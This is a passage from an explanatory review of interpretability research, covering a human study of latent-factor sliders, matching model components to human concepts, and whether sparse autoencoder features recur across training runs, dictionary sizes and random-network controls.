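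The experiments used images of simple shapes, curves made from a straight line plus a wave, and handwritten digits. For the shapes and curves, one version of the sliders controlled the true generating factors, such as size and horizontal position. For the digits, which have no known factors, the experiment compared five learned models. Of the 90 people recruited online for the study of shapes and curves, some did a different task. The study of digits had 105 participants. The table gives the average share of targets that participants matched with five-coordinate models. The digit task accepted looser matches, so its column is not comparable with the others.

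| What the sliders controlled | Shapes | Curves | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| True generating factors | 75% | 83% | – |
| Plain autoencoder | 15% | 34% | 38% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% | 40% |
| InfoGAN, which separates digit from style without labels | – | – | 51% |
| VAE with a penalty on dependence | – | – | 62% |
| The same, also trained with digit labels | – | – | 73% |

People did much better with the true factors than with the plain autoencoder, and the differences were statistically clear. Results for the VAE were usually in between but less certain. This is good evidence that people find it easier to work with generating factors than with mixtures of them. However, the designers of these data sets naturally chose factors that have names, so the causes behind natural images or texts may not be as easy to use.

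Among the digit models, the one that people used best had learned from labels. In a smaller study, ten students described their reasoning as they worked, and all of them found this model easier to understand than the plain autoencoder. Those who used the five-coordinate version gave its digit control similar names, such as "number" or "digit". They agreed less about the model that only penalised dependence, and their names for one of its sliders were "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". One student felt they understood some of its dimensions physically, but that "there's not an agreed upon word for it".

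In another version of the study, people saw example images and guessed whether one coordinate was low, medium or high. This task failed to separate good models from bad ones. On the curves, people answered 81% of questions correctly for the plain autoencoder and only 65% for the true factors, apparently because they matched pictures by eye without trying to understand the coordinate. Some true factors were also hard to judge from pictures. The "low" and "high" examples of rotation looked nearly identical, because a shape rotated by almost a full turn looks like one that has hardly turned. Accuracy on rotation and on the phase of the wave fell to about a third, which is what guessing would give. People may therefore misread a real factor with a familiar name if they see it on the wrong scale.

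The VAE for shapes had the opposite problem. Two of its sliders moved the shape diagonally, which confused a participant in a pilot study. Diagonal axes describe position as completely as horizontal and vertical ones, but people already have their own axes in mind when they look at a picture.

### Matching components to human concepts

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define a representation as interpretable if a machine and a particular person can use it to communicate. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" to understand a diagnosis, while it means nothing to the patient. The machine's components should therefore align with the concepts of the person receiving the explanation.

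Marconato's group argues that alignment requires more than disentanglement. For example, nonlinear ICA can recover the square of a source. A component that depends only on temperature, and is high on both the hottest and the coldest days, is disentangled, but someone who saw it only in summer would name it "heat" and then misunderstand it in winter. The group also considers people whose concepts influence one another. A representation with fully separate components may not match how such a person thinks.

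Ambiguities treated as harmless in identifiability theorems can still matter for naming. A network that reports whether two switches are in different positions works equally well if it represents both with up and down swapped. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model's concepts have "Latin" names and the one called "unum" matches the English "zero". Several consistent translations between the model's concepts and a person's may exist, so something outside the model has to select one. The paper uses a probe to match the model's concepts to the English ones.

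Uniqueness reduces the number of labelled examples needed to match components to concepts. If a method determines ten components up to order and sign, a person needs only enough examples to tell which component matches each concept, and with which sign. If it determines them only up to a linear map, each concept is an unknown direction with ten entries, and the labels have to determine all ten.

When people already know which concepts they want, it may be better to use labels. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested whether several methods could recover known concepts from language models as the concepts became more correlated in the training data. Probes trained with labels generally did substantially better than sparse autoencoders, which learn without them. Labels can't separate concepts that always vary together, but the paper notes that, in theory, a couple of examples where they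 vary separately may be enough. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) likewise describes matching human concepts as a major challenge for models that learn concepts without labels.

The assumptions in the identifiability theorems are about the data and the network, for example that the sources are independent, that their variances change between segments, or that later layers roughly preserve distances. These assumptions can be enough to determine a single set of components from the data. None of them concerns human concepts, so matching a component to a concept requires other evidence. In the study with sliders, that evidence came from the digit labels and from the designers who had chosen which factors to vary.

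Even someone who knows the whole generating process may have to choose which variables to count as factors. In the electrical circuit, the temperature determines the resistance, and the voltage equals the current times the resistance, so the temperature and the current determine everything else. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues consider a description with just these two as valid as one that also lists the resistance and the voltage, and say that the right level of detail depends on the task. For example, someone checking for overheating needs the temperature, and someone choosing a battery needs the voltage.

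## Whether features that recur across training runs carry meaning

In the study with sliders, the designers of the images knew the true factors. Nobody knows the true factors behind a language model's activations, so researchers often rerun a method to see whether it returns the same features. Most of the evidence from these reruns comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### How a sparse autoencoder decomposes activations

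An SAE approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ_j z_j d_j.

The offset b and the directions d_j are the same for every input. The weights z_j depend on the input, and all but a few are zero. Researchers call the list of weights the code. For example, a layer with 768 dimensions might have a dictionary of 4,096 directions, 40 of which are active on any one input.

The SAE's encoder computes the code by subtracting an offset from x, multiplying the result by a matrix and setting most of the values to zero. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest values. Older SAEs keep every positive value, and their training penalises the sum of these values, which pushes many of them to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

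Suppose we know the directions d_j, and let z and z′ be two codes with at most s active entries each. If both give the same x, then Σ_j (z_j − z′_j) d_j = 0, and at most 2s of these differences are nonzero. So if every set of 2s directions is linearly independent, all the differences are zero and the code is unique. In Kruskal's terms, the dictionary needs a k-rank of at least 2s. Three directions in a plane have a k-rank of at most 2, so codes with one active entry can be unique, but codes with two need not be.

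An SAE also has to learn the directions, which requires varied data. Reconstruction alone can't reliably separate features that always occur together (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), just as the animal couldn't be separated from the place in the pet photographs.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, studied a simplified model in which features are so rare that two are almost never active at once. They proved that if the dictionary has exactly as many entries as there are features, the best solution is unique and recovers the true features. They describe extreme rarity, a sparse encoder and a large enough dictionary as necessary conditions, but their counterexamples show only that recovery can fail without these conditions.

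For example, suppose three features lie along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the last two are equally active, they cancel, and no method can detect them from the activation. If the first two are equally active, the activation is proportional to (1, 1), and only one code with at most two positive weights produces this activation. So features don't always have to occur one at a time to be recoverable.

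### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder vector and its direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

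In a dictionary of about 33,000 features trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, 42% of the features were shared between training runs. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Paulo and Belrose also trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Features count as shared if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, so some shared features may still differ noticeably.

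The share of features that recur across runs depends on how researchers train the SAE. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs that penalise the sum of the weights were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of such SAEs with smaller dictionaries found an overlap above 90% in GPT-2. Squires and Ravikumar point out that each type of SAE makes implicit assumptions about how concepts are distributed, so changing the type also changes the model class.

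Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the training problem's many local optima, solutions that no small change improves. The uniqueness theorems are about the best solutions, so these differences don't contradict them, but researchers have to interpret the solution that training reaches.

Features that appear in only one run can still be nameable. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model used this description to predict whether the feature was active on a text, and scored 0.87 out of 1. The feature it was paired with in the other run was almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.10. On average, features found in more runs had better descriptions, so recurrence is some evidence that a feature is nameable.

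In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

The two smallest dictionaries had 768 and 1,536 features. Counting a similarity of at least 0.7 as a close match, 657 features in the larger dictionary had no close match in the smaller one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart had a similarity of about 0.3. The other 879 features had a close match, but since the smaller dictionary has only 768 features, some of them must share one, as one would expect when a broad feature splits into narrower ones.

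Adding an unmatched feature to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Adding a matched feature usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice.

Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts identified the right feature out of five in 73% of cases.

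This suggests that features in large dictionaries are often combinations, like the nine coloured shapes in Smith's example. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the features' directions. A feature also doesn't have to be indivisible for a person to name it. For example, someone can describe a feature for Einstein without breaking it down. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever works best for the task.

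### Stable directions with unstable codes

SAE users usually want to know which features are active on a particular text. That depends on the code, and Nelson and colleagues prove that a perfectly stable dictionary doesn't ensure a stable code.

Suppose a dictionary in the plane has the directions (1, 0) for "red", (0, 1) for "square" and (1, 1)/√2 for "red square", and that two may be active at once. The activation (2, 1) is 2 times "red" plus 1 times "square". It is also 1 times "red" plus √2 times "red square". Both codes are exact and have two active features. Two SAEs with this dictionary can therefore differ in whether "square" is active.

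The theorem shows that some dictionaries have this problem. For any continuous encoder that uses all of such a dictionary's directions, another continuous encoder is equally accurate but activates different features on some share of the inputs. This doesn't mean that the dictionaries of real SAEs have the problem.

A condition from compressed sensing, the restricted isometry property, rules it out. It requires that for every code with a limited number of active entries,

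(1 − δ) Σ_j z_j² ≤ |Σ_j z_j d_j|² ≤ (1 + δ) Σ_j z_j²,

where |·| is the length of a vector and δ is a small number. In other words, the combined vector must be about as long as it would be if the directions were perpendicular. The three directions above fail the condition if it has to cover codes with three active entries. With weights 1, 1 and −√2, the sum of the squared weights is 4, but the three vectors add up to zero. This code is the difference between the two codes for (2, 1).

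Nobody can check the condition for a whole dictionary, because 4,096 directions have more than 10⁹⁶ subsets of 40. Nelson's group therefore checks only combinations that come from the data, each formed by pooling the features active on two inputs. By their second theorem, two SAEs that satisfy this weaker condition and reconstruct almost every input accurately have nearly the same directions and codes, apart from order and sign, if the data are varied enough. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The data are varied enough only if, among other things, no two features always occur together and the weights vary freely within each combination.

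Based on this theory, they changed the TopK SAE in three ways. The first allows negative weights, because ordinary dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions. The second adds a penalty that pushes directions that are likely to be active together closer to perpendicular. The third lets the encoder refine its code over five steps. To measure how stable the codes were, they trained each version several times and matched features between each pair of runs. They calculated the overlap by dividing the number of features active in both runs by the number active in at least one. The table gives the average overlap.

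| Version | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (an image network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| With negative weights | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Also with the penalty | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Also with the five-step encoder | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

On artificial data made of exact sums of 40 directions from a list of 4,096, the three changes together made the codes almost perfectly stable. On real networks, the gains were smaller, and the five-step encoder gave the least stable codes even though it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson's group suspects that the remaining obstacle is that training may not find the best solution. Another possibility is that real activations are not sums of a few fixed directions, in which case the theorem may not apply. The theorem's guarantee is strongest when the error is close to zero, but the lowest error on Pythia-160M was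 0.148 for inputs scaled to length one.

Greater stability did not make the features better at detecting known concepts. In a test on Pythia-160M, all four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909, although the overlap of their codes ranged from 0.38 to 0.63.

### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that SAEs are more consistent than these results suggest. They assume that each activation is an exact sum of at most s features from a fixed list of "atomic features", that the feature directions satisfy one side of the restricted isometry property, and that every combination of s features occurs, with freely varying weights.

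Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than s active features per input. Any smaller dictionary needs at least 2s active features for some inputs. A dictionary of the same size with the same s must be identical, apart from the order of its features. Earlier theorems compared only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, so this theorem rules out more alternatives.

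Peng and colleagues illustrate the result with a person who often sees a tree by a sidewalk. The word "sidewalktree" would shorten most of this person's descriptions. But to describe a tree alone, they would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk. They would then use as many words as someone who has "tree" and "sidewalk".

Nine directions can describe Smith's coloured shapes with one active feature instead of two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the shapes don't meet its assumptions. No shape is both red and green, so some combinations never occur. A single direction for "red square" is enough if redness and squareness also have fixed strengths, but not if their strengths vary independently. Whether the theorem applies to a network therefore depends on how varied its combinations are, and many concepts in language exclude one another as colours do.

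Real dictionaries are probably too small to hold every feature. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove a "recovery principle" for dictionaries that allow the right number of active features and whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Such a dictionary with m entries recovers every feature that is active more often than a constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common. Larger dictionaries should therefore recover more features, starting with the most common.

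The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of the dictionary size m, so making the dictionary four times as large only doubles that number. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested whether SAEs recover the true features of artificial data. The data had 100 dimensions and 3,200 true features, about 20 of which were active at a time, and the SAEs had the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three types recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, as the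 recovery principle predicts.

When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while another type of SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200 features and still explained about 67% of the variance. An accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

### Tests of the theory

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions from the recovery principle. Many features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets. Large dictionaries should contain both general features, such as "food", and more specific ones, such as "potatoes".

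They tested the predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that, for example, a search engine can compare texts. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the vectors of 90 million texts. Like Paulo and Belrose, they used a similarity threshold of 0.7 to define a match.

For one model, 72.6% of the features in the dictionary of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, and for the other, 69.4% did. Instead matching features by which texts activated them gave 59.7% and 66.4%. These results are compatible with the findings of Leask and colleagues, because a larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's features and add many more.

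The test of the second prediction used SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on five collections of texts. The collections differed in content. In one pair, for example, only one collection contained data sets built from Wikipedia. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched across pairs of collections, while the share of principal components that matched was usually about 1% and never more than 15%. So similar data alone don't make every method return similar directions. But principal components are a weak baseline, because two components with similar variances can rotate into each other when the data change slightly.

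The third test used known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and biological species. For each category, Peng and colleagues chose the feature that best identified it and scored that feature on new examples. The two largest dictionaries had the highest average scores at every level of the hierarchies. They also have more features to choose from, but testing on new examples limits that advantage.

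Some general features disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in larger ones. In a dictionary of size 512, a feature for the initial letter "a" was active on 96% of the examples that began with "ab". This fell to 24% in a dictionary of size 2,048, because a separate feature was active on most of them instead. In the largest dictionary, it was 95%. The effect vanished when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest ones. So the splitting reported by Leask and colleagues, among others, may come partly from allowing too few active features.

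The third test is the strongest evidence that the features mean something, because it compares them with categories that the SAE never received. In the first two tests, all the dictionaries came from the same method, so they could share a distortion, just as principal component analysis can produce rotated factors in every study. Paulo and Belrose's results only partly fit the theory. The features that were active most often tended to recur in all nine runs, but a significant number of features found in only one run were also active often.

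Embedding models differ from the networks in which researchers found instability. An embedding model has to summarise a text's content in one vector, so a few topics may describe its output especially well. The layers inside a language model compute a vector for every token and also pass on information that later layers need to predict the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest studying these internal activations next. Their results show that dictionaries can be fairly stable in networks that represent whole texts, but not that the same is true inside language models.

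They also compared the two embedding models' largest dictionaries, which have roughly 131,000 features each. About 11,000 features had a counterpart in the other model that was active on much the same texts, including one that responded to mechanical bearings. This recurrence is more informative than agreement between two SAEs trained on the same network, because it can't come from the quirks of one network. It could still come from the texts or the shared method.

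### Random networks and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. They then automatically scored written descriptions of the features, much as Paulo and Belrose had done.

In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. A control in which every occurrence of a word received a new random vector scored near chance. So the descriptions captured something that the network had not learned. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, since most words and topics are rare, and that random layers preserve or amplify this structure.

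In the trained model, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they were more abstract, while those in the random networks still responded to one or a few. A feature for a single word can be named and matches something real in the text, but it reveals nothing about what the network learned. Such features could well recur in every run, because the words recur in the data.

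The scores sometimes distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap in their smaller models, and they cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which similar scores distinguished the two well for one-layer networks. In another study, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues think language may be different because its concepts are sparse even before a network processes them.

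Korznikov and colleagues applied a similar control to the SAE instead of the network. They kept part of the SAE at or near random values and trained the rest on activations from a real language model, Gemma 2 2B. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed random. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

The second version almost matched ordinary SAEs. In the main comparison, its descriptions scored 0.87 against 0.90, and a single feature detected a known concept with an accuracy of 0.69 against 0.72. But its directions were not really random. A unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting value, so training could still turn these vectors substantially towards useful directions.

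The completely random dictionary, a stricter control, did clearly worse than an ordinary SAE on some measures. For one type of SAE, it explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary version. But in at least one setting it detected known concepts as accurately as an ordinary SAE, at 0.70 for both. Korznikov and colleagues explain that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs. Joshi and colleagues likewise see such failures as a reason to evaluate and constrain SAEs better.

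### What interventions add

Recurrence, descriptions and concept detection all rely on observing when features are active. Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy to separate the claims that different kinds of evidence support. Observations show which things occur together, interventions show what changes when someone alters a component, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case. The table gives their example of a language model that refuses harmful requests.

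| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be read from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses | Altering this layer affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is the only mechanism, or the change will work on new kinds of request |
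| For one request that the model wrongly answered, a particular change would have led to a refusal | The change would have worked for this request | It would work for other requests |

Training an SAE shows that some sparse set of directions reconstructs the activations well, and a good description of a feature lets a person predict when it is active. Neither shows that the set is unique or that the network uses the feature. Retraining the SAE can provide evidence of uniqueness, but that evidence is still observational because retraining changes nothing in the network.

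If adding a feature's direction to the activations changes the output, that is evidence of control. To claim that the direction is the network's own variable for honesty, for example, one would also need to show that it works across different kinds of text and doesn't affect other concepts. Ideally, its effects would also combine with the rest of the computation as the explanation predicts.

Korznikov and colleagues included an intervention test of this kind, called RAVEL. It takes a statement such as "Paris is in France" and computes the SAE's code for "Paris". A trained mask then determines which features to replace with their values for another city, such as Tokyo. A successful edit changes the model's output to place Paris in Japan but keeps French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

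Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.72, and the version whose directions could move a little scored 0.73. The completely random dictionary scored between 0.57 and 0.62, so learning the directions did help. But the mask chooses among about 74,000 features, enough that even random directions allow a fair amount of targeted editing. A high score is therefore evidence that editing these features changes the answer, but only weak evidence that each feature is a unit the network itself uses.

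Two random dictionaries with different starting values would share almost no directions, yet both would probably allow edits of this quality. Successful edits therefore can't identify the right set of features, just as the removal test couldn't distinguish between two descriptions of x1² + x2².
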